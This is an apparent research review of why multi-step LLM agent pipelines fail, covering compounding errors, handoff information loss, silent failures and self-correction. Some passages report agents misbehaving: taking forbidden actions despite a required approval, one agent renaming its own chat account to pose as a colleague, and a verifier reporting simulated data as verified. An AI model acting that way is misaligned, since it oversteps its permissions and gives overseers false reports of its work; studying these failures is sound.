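In February 2026 Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted curves in which the failure rate can rise or fall during a task. The best fit for every model was a falling rate, which would mean that an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Ord also noted that two kinds of curve fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

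The failure rate can fall even if no task becomes safer, though, as Ord warned in a footnote to the first paper. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, 5% of tasks fail at the first step. After ten successful steps, 74% of the surviving tasks are easy, so only 2.6% fail at the next step. METR's data seem to contain a mixture like this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. The attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the model and the task's length.

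*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that repeated attempts can also help to separate the two explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both involve two hours at the same risk. Two successes at one hour are more likely than one at two hours if the failure rate rises during a task, and less likely if it falls.

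Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results for the five strongest models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, pointed to a rising rate. The evidence for a rise is weaker in the newer release, and disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The method also assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. If longer tasks are harder for AI from the start, the data would look the same even if the failure rate stayed constant during each task. Ord's first hypothesis is therefore less clearly wrong than he concluded in February, but nobody has shown that it is right.

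### Predicted and observed success

A more direct test is to measure the success rate of each step separately and compare the product of these rates with the success rate of the whole chain. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) did this in *APIFlow-Bench*, with 19 models and a set of simulated web services. A typical subtask might require the agent to renew an expired login and fetch a reading. The benchmark included each subtask both alone and in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, the predicted and actual success rates were both about 84%. For chains of 20, the models did far better than the product predicted.

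Mittal's study allows a similar check without measuring each step separately. The models had to follow a hidden chain of items, using a tool to reveal each link. If the success rate per step is constant, doubling the length should square the chance of success, so the results for 8 links predict those for 16.

| Study | Model and length | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 19 models, 20 subtasks | 41% | 74% |
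| Wan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, 20 subtasks | 35% | 73% |
| Mittal | Qwen2.5-72B, 16 links | 76% | 13% |
| Mittal | DeepSeek-V3, 16 links | 45% | 27% |
| Mittal | GPT-4o mini, 16 links | 4% | 7% |

Part of the surplus in Wan and colleagues' results comes from how they counted. They graded only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, and a typical successful run of a 20-subtask chain took just 14 calls, so fewer than 20 steps could spoil the chain. Difficulty was again unequal, with failures concentrated in particular tasks. In 169 of the 219 failed runs behind the 74% figure, the agent had done everything correctly except deliver the final answer, and two of the nine simulated settings accounted for 167 of those 169 runs.

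Mittal's percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per figure, but the result for Qwen2.5-72B is too far from the prediction to be bad luck. Across the study, a constant success rate fit the results better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so a curve that fits well overall can still give bad predictions for longer tasks.

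Other experiments have found the same shortfall within a single long response. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on repetitive work without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In all 19 combinations of model and task variant, accuracy stayed high and then collapsed, at lengths between 7 and 344, whereas independent errors would have made it fall exponentially with length. In the letter task, no position depends on any other, so the link between errors must come from the model. *R-Horizon* (2025) found that on series of linked problems, models fell further below their theoretical accuracy as the series got longer.

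A single *p* may not describe even one model on one task. The model in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had to recognise duplicates in a long series of records and keep a count. It made more mistakes with duplicates as the run went on, but its count stayed perfect. When irrelevant text preceded each step, however, the count failed in every run.

### A warning and a design target

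The rule is still a good warning against being satisfied with 90% or 95% per step. Narasimhan (2026) uses it this way in *Less Is More*, noting that an agent that makes four tool calls to query a program's code would succeed only 66% of the time if each call were 90% accurate. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the agents got 25% of results correct, compared with 58% for a design in which the model fills in a short form and ordinary code does the rest. But Narasimhan didn't measure the accuracy of individual calls, so compounding is only one possible explanation for the gap.

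The rule also helps set targets. When errors are rare, the chance of failure is roughly *n*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*), so a builder can halve it by halving the number of model steps, the error rate (with a better model, say, or by voting among several calls), or the share of errors that go unrepaired. Such a target is safe even if errors aren't independent. If each of 20 steps is wrong in at most 0.05% of live runs, at most 1% of runs can contain an error. The error rates must be measured in the live chain, though, because a step may do worse there than in its own tests.

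A forecast for a particular system must also account for how many steps can spoil the result, how often later steps repair an error, and how strongly errors cluster. Leaving these out made the predictions in the table too low by more than 30 percentage points in one study and too high by more than 60 in the other. Someone who can run the system often enough to measure all three factors could instead measure how often the whole chain succeeds.

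Adding calls can make a system more reliable, though the rule might suggest otherwise. Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro multiply long strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. In one call, its accuracy fell to one half at a length of about 80. Splitting the string into two halves handled by separate calls raised this length to 136, and splitting it into three parts raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited less because it often failed to combine the parts correctly. Even when both halves were correct, it succeeded only 82% of the time.

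## What is lost when one model hands text to another?

Splitting a long string between several calls worked for Hou and colleagues because the call that multiplied one half needed nothing from the other half. Few tasks split into independent parts like this. Usually one call has to read something and write a note containing what the next call will need, which it can't predict exactly. The next call receives only that note, so it can't distinguish a fact that was left out from one that never existed.

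If, as before, the first call's prompt doesn't ask about recalls, the refund pipeline can lose the recall exception in this way even if every call follows its instructions.

| Call | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the facts | The customer's email | "Kettle, bought 2 March. Request dated 14 May, 73 days later. Wants a refund." |
| 2. Find the policy rule | The note from call 1, and the handbook | The same facts, plus "No refund after 60 days." |
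| 3. Decide | The facts and the rule | "Refuse. The request is past 60 days." |

The second call found the full rule in the handbook, but nothing in its input suggested a recall, so it kept only the part of the rule that seemed to apply. The third call therefore lacked both the recall letter and the exception that made the letter matter. Adding only one of them to the third call's input would probably not change the decision.

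What a sender should write can also depend on what other senders write. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) studies a coordinator that has to cover appointments with outside providers. For each appointment, a specialist reads a record of which provider is available, if any. The specialist can send only a yes or a no, to report either whether one particular provider is available or whether any provider is. The coordinator can then read full records, but incurs a penalty for doing so.

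With 128 appointments, 32 of which needed an outside provider, the best plan had 44 specialists report whether anyone was available and the other 84 report on a particular provider. The coordinator then had to read 24.1 records on average, compared with 32.0 or 34.6 if all specialists sent the same kind of report. The specialists were identical, so a specialist's own job didn't determine which report it should send. In a smaller trial with LLM agents, every report was correct, but the coordinator still read an average of 1.00 to 1.58 further records, depending on which facts the reports contained.

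### A limit on what the receiver can know

Information theory limits what any receiver can do with a message. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the sender can see, and *M* the message it writes. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

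Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No matter how well the sender rewrites *C*, the new text can't contain more information about *Y* than *C* did.

The same is true of error rates. Anyone who has *C* could write *M* from it and then do whatever the receiver would do with *M*, so the lowest achievable error rate with *C* can't be higher than the lowest with *M*.

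Suppose one late refund request in ten concerns a recalled item, and the first note never mentions recalls. With such notes, the decision call does best by refusing every late request, which is wrong 10% of the time. A better model can't lower this error rate unless it can get more information.

The total information lost between *C* and the last message in a chain is the sum of the losses at each interface. None of these losses can be negative, so a later stage can't recover what an earlier one dropped. *Re-grounding* avoids this limit by showing a later component the original task again alongside the message it received, so that it has both *C* and *M*.

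The argument has two conditions that real systems often break. One is that everything in the message comes from *C*. An agent that runs a search or a test adds new information, and a pipeline with such an agent can do better than a single call that has only *C*. Ao and colleagues prove more generally that, without new information, no network of agents can beat an ideal decision maker that has all the information the network has. In one of their trials, a planner got 5 of 8 assignments right. A reviewer that saw only the same reports also got 5 right, while a reviewer that could request the full records got all 8.

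The other condition is that the receiver makes the best possible use of its input. Real models often use long or cluttered texts badly, in which case a short message may work better than the full text. This may be why splitting the string helped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Tran and Kiela predicted that a single call would do at least as well as several agents when the text is short and clean. They tested this with four models on questions that require linking several facts, and gave each design the same total budget of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0% and a pipeline 37.6%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the pipeline averaged 36.4% and the single call 29.0%. At all budgets above 100 tokens, the single call was the best design or statistically tied with the best. The comparison is less reliable for the two Gemini models, because the visible reasoning from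 a single call was much shorter than its budget allowed.

The inequality doesn't quantify how much is lost in a handoff. Ao and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% in a chain of five stages. Their design was harsh, because they instructed the first stage not to answer the question and never showed the question to the later stages. Accuracy also depended on the kind of message. It was 75.2% when stages passed on probabilities and 58.1% when they passed on prose.

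### The decomposition tax

A comparison between one call and several changes more than the messages. To measure the cost of the messages alone, *The Decomposition Tax* kept the model, the calls and their instructions the same and changed only what each call could see. In the *strict* arm of the experiment, the first call reads a mathematics problem and every later call reads only the previous call's output. In the *full* arm, every later call also sees the original problem. The tax is the difference in accuracy:

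TAX = acc(full) − acc(strict)

In the main pipeline, the first of four calls lists the numerical quantities and the question, and the second turns the list into expressions to compute. These are the results for four models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with a single call for comparison:

| Model | Strict | Full | Tax (points) | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
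| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

The whole study covered 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. In the main pipeline, the tax was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than 5 points, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap. But the re-grounded main pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons, so someone who wanted only the right answers to these problems would have done better with a single call.

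The full arm gives each call more information but also a longer prompt, and the added length alone might have helped. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo that kept the problem's layout but blanked out all but at most one word. On GSM-Hard, accuracy with the placebo was 0.5 to 1 point lower than in the strict arm for the three models tested, so the improvement came from the problem's content. Showing half of the problem also recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered only 15–40%. A problem that lacks one condition is presumably about as hard to solve as one that lacks several.

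Much of the tax depends on the wording of one instruction. An invented example is the problem "Anna has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. How many does Ben have?" A list of its quantities might be "12 apples; 3; find Ben's apples". This gives the receiving model both numbers but doesn't show whether to multiply, divide or subtract. In a three-stage pipeline with gemma-3-12B, the tax was 36.5 points when the instruction asked for such a list, and 7.0 points when it also asked for "every relationship stated between them". The added words lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

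Asking for prose instead of a list also helped gemma-3-12B. The tax was 11.5 points for prose without the request for relationships and 4.5 points with it. Prose may keep some relationships even without that request, because it is hard to write a sentence without saying how its parts relate.

If only one later stage can receive the original problem, it should be the one after the handoff that loses information. Anything an earlier stage draws from the problem still has to pass through that handoff. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, giving the problem to the stage before the loss lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while giving it to the stage after the loss raised accuracy by 23.5 points. Giving it to every stage raised accuracy only slightly more, by 25.0 points. The stage after the loss was the better choice for all seven models on both sets of problems.

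The researchers couldn't find a reliable rule for predicting which stage would lose accuracy. Before running two new pipelines, they registered a candidate rule and the results that would refute it. Under this rule, a stage would lose accuracy if its prompt allowed it to output only expressions, but not if the prompt let it reason afresh. Of the four predictions that could distinguish this rule from a simpler one, three failed and the fourth couldn't be tested.

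One of the new pipelines passed the same kind of shortened list to two stages, one that could only output expressions and one that could reason. With gemma-3-12B, re-grounding the expression-only stage gained 9 points, while re-grounding the reasoning stage gained 46. The reasoning stage also did most of the solving, which may be why it needed the problem more. A builder therefore has to re-ground one stage at a time to find out where the loss matters.

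The size of the tax may not carry over to other work. Both sets of problems were mathematical, and the tax was lower in all four comparisons in a small test with a word puzzle. The strict arm is also unusually restrictive, because each call loses the earlier messages as well as the original problem. But the refund pipeline's decision call is restricted in much the same way, since it receives neither the email nor the first note.

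### Copying is easier than selecting

Earlier experiments had suggested that text degrades whenever models pass it along. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short documents from English into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item originally described a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten rounds through Thai, it described a bus that had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock had hit it.

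The damage was much smaller when the other language was French, and stricter prompts and a lower temperature reduced it. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and few products translate a text a hundred times, so these results are a poor guide to current pipelines.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested a task closer to a handoff at work. Each text was a briefing with twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. Six model calls in a row rewrote the briefing. Each call received only the previous version and was instructed to pass on all of it. After every step, a strong model answered twelve questions from the current version, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

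Zeng compared five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON (a standard format with named fields), three-part statements, and pairs of labels and values. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every format, and prose with the instruction lost none. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, only 61–82% of the facts survived, depending on the format.

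The small model's results also show why the best format can depend on the length of the chain. After one step, prose with the precise instruction kept 96% of the facts and JSON kept 80%, because the small model often lost facts when it sorted them into fields. But over the next five steps, prose lost another 14.5 percentage points and JSON lost only 4.7. Prose was still slightly ahead after six steps, but JSON might overtake it in a longer chain. The small model almost always produced valid JSON, so checking the format would have caught few of the losses.

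*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found a similar split between weak and strong models when one call writes a plan for another. On 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60% without a plan, 59% with a free-text plan, and 53% when the plan had to follow a fixed structure. Claude Opus 5 scored 95% in all three cases. On easier word problems, however, the fixed structure raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 86.5% to 90.8%.

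Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In chains run with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83–100% of the chains, depending on the format. Correct names survived about as often. The error didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts. No format corrected it, and none could have, since nothing else in the briefing implied the right name.

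Different instructions probably explain much of the gap between Zeng's near-perfect relay and the 40-point tax. Zeng told every stage to pass on everything, so none had to judge what mattered. The first stage in *The Decomposition Tax* had to choose what to include, and with gemma-3-12B, changing that instruction alone reduced the tax from 36.5 points to 7.0. The models also differed, and a larger model may lose less.

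Giving a stage extra work doesn't necessarily make it lose facts either. In another test with DeepSeek-v4-flash, each stage first had to explain which item in the briefing was most urgent and then pass on the whole briefing. The share of facts that survived changed by less than half a percentage point on average in every format. Facts are at risk when a stage has to decide what to leave out or replace the facts with a conclusion based on them, and most useful components do one or the other.

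### Requirements that lose their force

A message can also mention a requirement without making clear that it is required, and counting the facts in the message can miss this loss. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send a summary to a supplier. A reviewer correctly notes that the required security approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

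Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind with six model configurations. In every trial, the reviewer had correctly identified something that had to happen before the agent could act. They varied how the handoff presented this requirement and measured how often it disappeared or became a mere caveat, and how often the next agent chose a forbidden action.

| Handoff | Requirement lost or weakened | Forbidden action |
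|---|---|---|
| States the requirement directly | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves the approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeats that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Summarises over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fits the requirement into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cites a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A higher rate of damaged notes doesn't always lead to a higher rate of forbidden actions. Repeated summarising damaged nearly every note, but agents given those notes took the forbidden action about half as often as when the note left the approval to them. An agent can be cautious even with a damaged note, so a good outcome doesn't show that the handoff worked.

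Sun and colleagues replayed 64 notes, most of them damaged, to separate the note from the agent's response to it. Agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Adding a full description of the requirement, including who could approve the action and what to do meanwhile, reduced this to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation, without changing the notes, reduced it to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the notes were still damaged, so another agent that read them without the extra instruction could make the same mistake.

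The percentages probably overstate how often this happens in practice. The tasks were synthetic, and the conditions gave the writer a reason to soften the requirement. The next agent's normal instructions also told it to treat the note as authoritative and proceed despite caveats. Still, the trials show that a handoff can cancel the effect of a correct finding even when the finding stays in the text.

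A similar loss could make the refund pipeline approve refunds it should refuse. Suppose the handbook requires the shop to check a recalled item's serial number before it pays. The second call might write "Item recalled, refund due. Serial number to be confirmed." The third call could reasonably approve the refund and leave the check for later, but no later call does it. Someone who compared the note with the handbook would find that it mentions the recall, the refund and the serial number, but omits the requirement to check the number before paying.

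Models can also stop following rules without any handoff. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents kept following rules given near the start of a long technical conversation. Some rules required an action, such as including an incident number in every response, and others prohibited one, such as using bullet points. When the conversation also contained descriptions of 20 extra tools, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time.

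Three of the four models with detailed results showed this difference between required and forbidden behaviour. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost all the rules throughout. Gamage attributes the decline to the growing amount of text, which draws the model's attention away from the rules. The difference may also arise because an agent can copy the incident number from its earlier responses, whereas a rule against bullet points leaves nothing to copy. All the rules concerned formatting or wording, so it isn't known whether models would stop following more important prohibitions as quickly.

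These results suggest a drawback to showing every component everything. Re-grounding can restore a missing fact, but the added text may lead a component to neglect a rule that is still in its context. *The Decomposition Tax* reported a modest increase in text, with the full arm typically processing 17% more tokens than the strict arm. The increase would be much larger for a component that needs a long contract or a month of emails. Gamage found that repeating the rules before compliance had broken down restored it, so a builder may need to choose which parts of the original to repeat as well as which component should see them.

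## Why do wrong messages travel on without an alarm?

If the refund pipeline's decision step were ordinary code, it would probably contain a test such as "more than 60 days and not recalled". If the extraction step hadn't supplied the value for "recalled" that this test needs, most programs would stop with an error naming the missing field. The shop's programmer would learn of the fault from the first late request.

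The LLM call that makes the decision receives a note that doesn't mention the recall letter and a rule without its exception. Together they look like an ordinary late request. A language model can compute a next token for any text, so the missing information doesn't force it to stop, and the likely continuation here is to refuse the request.

Ordinary code can hide the same error. If a programmer had decided that a missing field means "no", the program would refuse the refund just as quietly. But somebody has to write that rule, and anyone who reads the code can find it. An LLM call can treat missing information as "no" without anyone having written such a rule.

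### Errors without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much an error message matters by giving six models 24 tasks that required tools, such as a file system or a travel-booking service. The harness was set to tamper with one tool call in four fifths of the 1,920 trials. In some of these, the agent received an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others, the tool returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20–60% or a list with one item missing. Another model, which didn't know whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

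Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detect errors, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. The rates were almost identical for the three kinds of explicit error, although each required a different response. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it would count as not noticing, so the true rates may be higher. Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without this instruction and 59.6% with it.

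Missing content seems harder to notice than wrong content. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had models check doctors' notes against transcripts of the consultations. Each pair of notes differed by one error, and a judge succeeded if it rated the flawed note lower, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. These judges had the full transcript, but the refund pipeline's decision call doesn't have the customer's email, which makes omissions even harder for it to detect.

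Fox and colleagues suggest that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Detection partly recovered when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes that had omissions, with 6.2% false alarms.

The way language models work may also help explain why they miss omissions. A model relates each token to the others through attention, and a gap contains no token to attend to. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) proposed this explanation after asking models to compare a document with its original and find the missing lines. Marking each missing line with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The models tested are now old, but the result suggests a simple improvement to the refund pipeline. A note that never mentions recalls probably won't prompt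 the decision call to ask about them, but adding "Recall: not stated" might.

An LLM can also turn an explicit error into plausible text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. A logging bug saved a web server's error page where a later LLM call expected industry news. The call wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user in a routine digest, even though every test had passed. Wu calls this behaviour *fail-plausible*. The case comes from a single system that Wu operates, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

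### Faults injected between agents

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem with *fault injection*, which means deliberately corrupting or removing something in a run to see what follows. The researchers ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including online shopping, programming and office work, with three small or inexpensive models. In each system, a worker agent receives a request, makes observations with its tools, and passes its evidence to the part of the system that verifies it and decides. The researchers interfered at each of these three points by dropping messages, delaying them, replaying old ones, altering their content, or removing part of the content while leaving the message readable.

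They also caused faults in the network underneath the agents. In 36% of these 3,600 runs, the agents' messages showed no recorded symptom. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text. Network software has long used checksums, numbers computed from the data, to detect damage, and it can then resend the data.

Faults in the messages themselves did much more harm. Of the 15,882 runs in which such a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures and classed 20.7% of them as silent, meaning the run continued without an immediate rejection or stop and failed later.

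| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Request never delivered | 2.3% |
| Evidence late or never delivered | 0% |

The overall 20.7% figure depends on the mix of faults the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict the rate in a live system. Comparing the faults is more useful. When an expected message never arrives, the next agent has nothing to work on and the run visibly stalls, whereas a partial message gives the agent enough to continue.

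In one run on a discussion forum, a message reached the verifier without three required pieces of evidence, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task required supporting evidence. Some of the silent failures may therefore be correct answers that lack evidence, which would matter a lot in an audit but little in a search for a book title.

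Silent failures also occur when nobody injects a fault. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-focused tasks. In these failures, the work could pass its unit tests despite a security omission.

However, a disturbance doesn't always ruin a run. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, 10.3% of the runs in which the fault had a recorded effect on later work still succeeded (1,457 runs). Some tasks gave the agents another chance to get the lost information. In website administration, for example, the worker repeatedly looked up tables. After losing one observation, the worker received another table in 82 of 110 comparable runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

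### A second path to the evidence

The study compared three topologies. In the *sequential* one, a planner instructs the worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a decision agent. The *flat* topology keeps this chain, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision agent. In the *hierarchical* topology, a supervisor both assigns the work and receives the evidence. Under faults, the flat systems completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for the sequential systems and 3.2% for the hierarchical ones.

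The flat topology did better because the extra path carried a second copy of the evidence. When the evidence message to the verifier disappeared, switching from the sequential to the flat topology raised the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When a fault altered that message, the gain was 42.3 points. But when the fault affected the request or the observation, the gain was less than one point, because the worker had no good evidence to send along either path.

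These results overstate how robust the flat topology is in general. Five of the six faults in the main experiment hit the evidence message, where the second path helps, and left the copy on that path intact. When the same fault hit every path in a smaller test, all 18 flat runs failed. Still, the results show that a better model can't easily make up for a missing path. In comparable runs, switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3–27.0% of failures, while switching to another of the three models rescued 0.2–4.5%.

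The second path also did little to reduce silent failures. In matched runs, 94.6% of sequential systems and 32.1% of flat ones failed, but the share of all systems that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up more than half of the failures in the flat systems. One likely reason is that a second copy can replace a message that never arrived, whereas an incomplete message still arrives and may be accepted.

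Zhou and colleagues then tested two kinds of protection on runs that had failed without them. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates rescued 67.9% of 106 failures. Checking whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetching it again if it wasn't, rescued the other 32.1%. The two protections rescued no runs in common. In this experiment, the check raised the success rate for partly missing content from 55.6% to 100%. On the discussion-forum tasks, it raised the rate from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

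This kind of check needs a partial specification, because someone must first decide what the evidence has to contain. It also needs a source the fault has not affected. The combined protections rescued all 18 sequential runs when a fault corrupted only the first evidence message, but none when the fault also corrupted the messages sent to repair the damage.

Success rates can hide errors that such checks find. In one test, every flat run succeeded despite an injected fault, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of them. The evidence check prevented this, but the success rate didn't reflect the benefit because it was already 100%. The same bad evidence could cause a failure in a system without a second path.

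### Evidence that agents ignore

Agents often receive information that contradicts an error and carry on anyway. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a run from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then download the code and start a server. It was using the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received contained evidence of the mistake, but it reacted to neither. (*TheAgentCompany* reports a similar shortcut in which the agent renamed another user.)

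For their main study, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems, looking in each for the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Agents thus had plenty of time to reuse a wrong belief or plan, or to notice that it was wrong.

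In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. For example, one verifier had to confirm the distances to some gyms. It noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Together, these two groups make up 60 of the 68 runs (88%). Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

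Some part of the system flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response to the flag fully removed the wrong information or plan. Typically, an orchestrator detected that the agents were looping and wrote a new plan based on the same false information, which led them back into the loop in a different form.

Because the study included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover. If a response had removed the error, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The software agents that Rahman and colleagues studied, for instance, still solved 72% of their tasks after a first mistake. The finding that no response worked is therefore mainly useful for describing how recoveries fail.

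The figures also depend on an LLM's judgement, because separate instances of Claude read and labelled the runs. The study reports no measure of agreement with human annotators. People had previously marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of them, although the two labels are defined somewhat differently. Neither this comparison nor the study's other outside check, a text search, tests the 72% and 88% figures. A reader who knows that a run failed can also recognise contrary evidence more easily.

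The text search turned up another way to lose an error. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a call from the orchestrator and ended its work. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The error message was explicit, but ordinary code replaced it with something that looked like a normal result.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

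Noticing an error is only half of a repair. In the earlier formula for a checker, *c* was the share of errors that it fixes. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, separate two abilities that this number combines. A later stage first has to reject a wrong answer from an earlier one, which it does for a share *d* of wrong answers. Then it has to produce a right answer instead, which it does for a share *g* of those it rejects. So *c* = *dg*, and the accuracy after the later stage is:

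*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*dg*

As before, *p* is the accuracy of the incoming answers and *fb* is the share of right answers that the stage spoils.

Suppose the shop adds a call that reviews 1,000 refund amounts, of which 900 are right. The call spoils 2% of the right amounts, or 18. It rejects 60 of the 100 wrong ones, but only a quarter of its new amounts are right, so it corrects 15. The shop ends up with 900 − 18 + 15 = 897 right amounts, or in terms of the formula:

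0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.897

The call detected most of the errors but still made the results slightly worse. If it detected every error, the total would rise only to 907. If it still detected 60 errors but corrected half of them, the total would rise to 912. Better correction would therefore help the shop more than perfect detection.

The same call would help a weaker pipeline. A stage raises accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils, which happens when *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *fb*), here 0.15/0.17, or about 88%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that if the two rates stay constant, repeating the stage moves accuracy towards this value from any starting point. In its experiments, models answered the same questions again over five rounds, and rates measured in a single round predicted the accuracy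 curves well. The formula builds on *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which split self-correction into keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones.

Nilayam and colleagues measured how often models were wrong after changing an answer. They tested five models on mathematics and science questions, with either three agents debating an answer or one model reviewing its own. Across the 14 combinations of model, question set and method that they analysed, the new answer was wrong in 53–94% of changes. The rate at which models changed answers varied much more, from about 1% to 22%. A change doesn't prove that the model had noticed an error, because it may have recalculated and got a different result.

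The range of 53–94% probably overstates how badly models correct errors. According to the paper, fewer than 2% of changes started from a right answer, but this doesn't fit its other results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 21.65% of them, and about a third of the changes led to a right answer. If nearly all of the changed answers had been wrong before, accuracy should have risen by about 7 points, but it fell by 2. Answers the scoring program couldn't read may explain up to 6 points of the difference, but some right answers must also have become wrong. The range mixes failed corrections with right answers that became wrong, so the formula needs a separate term for each.

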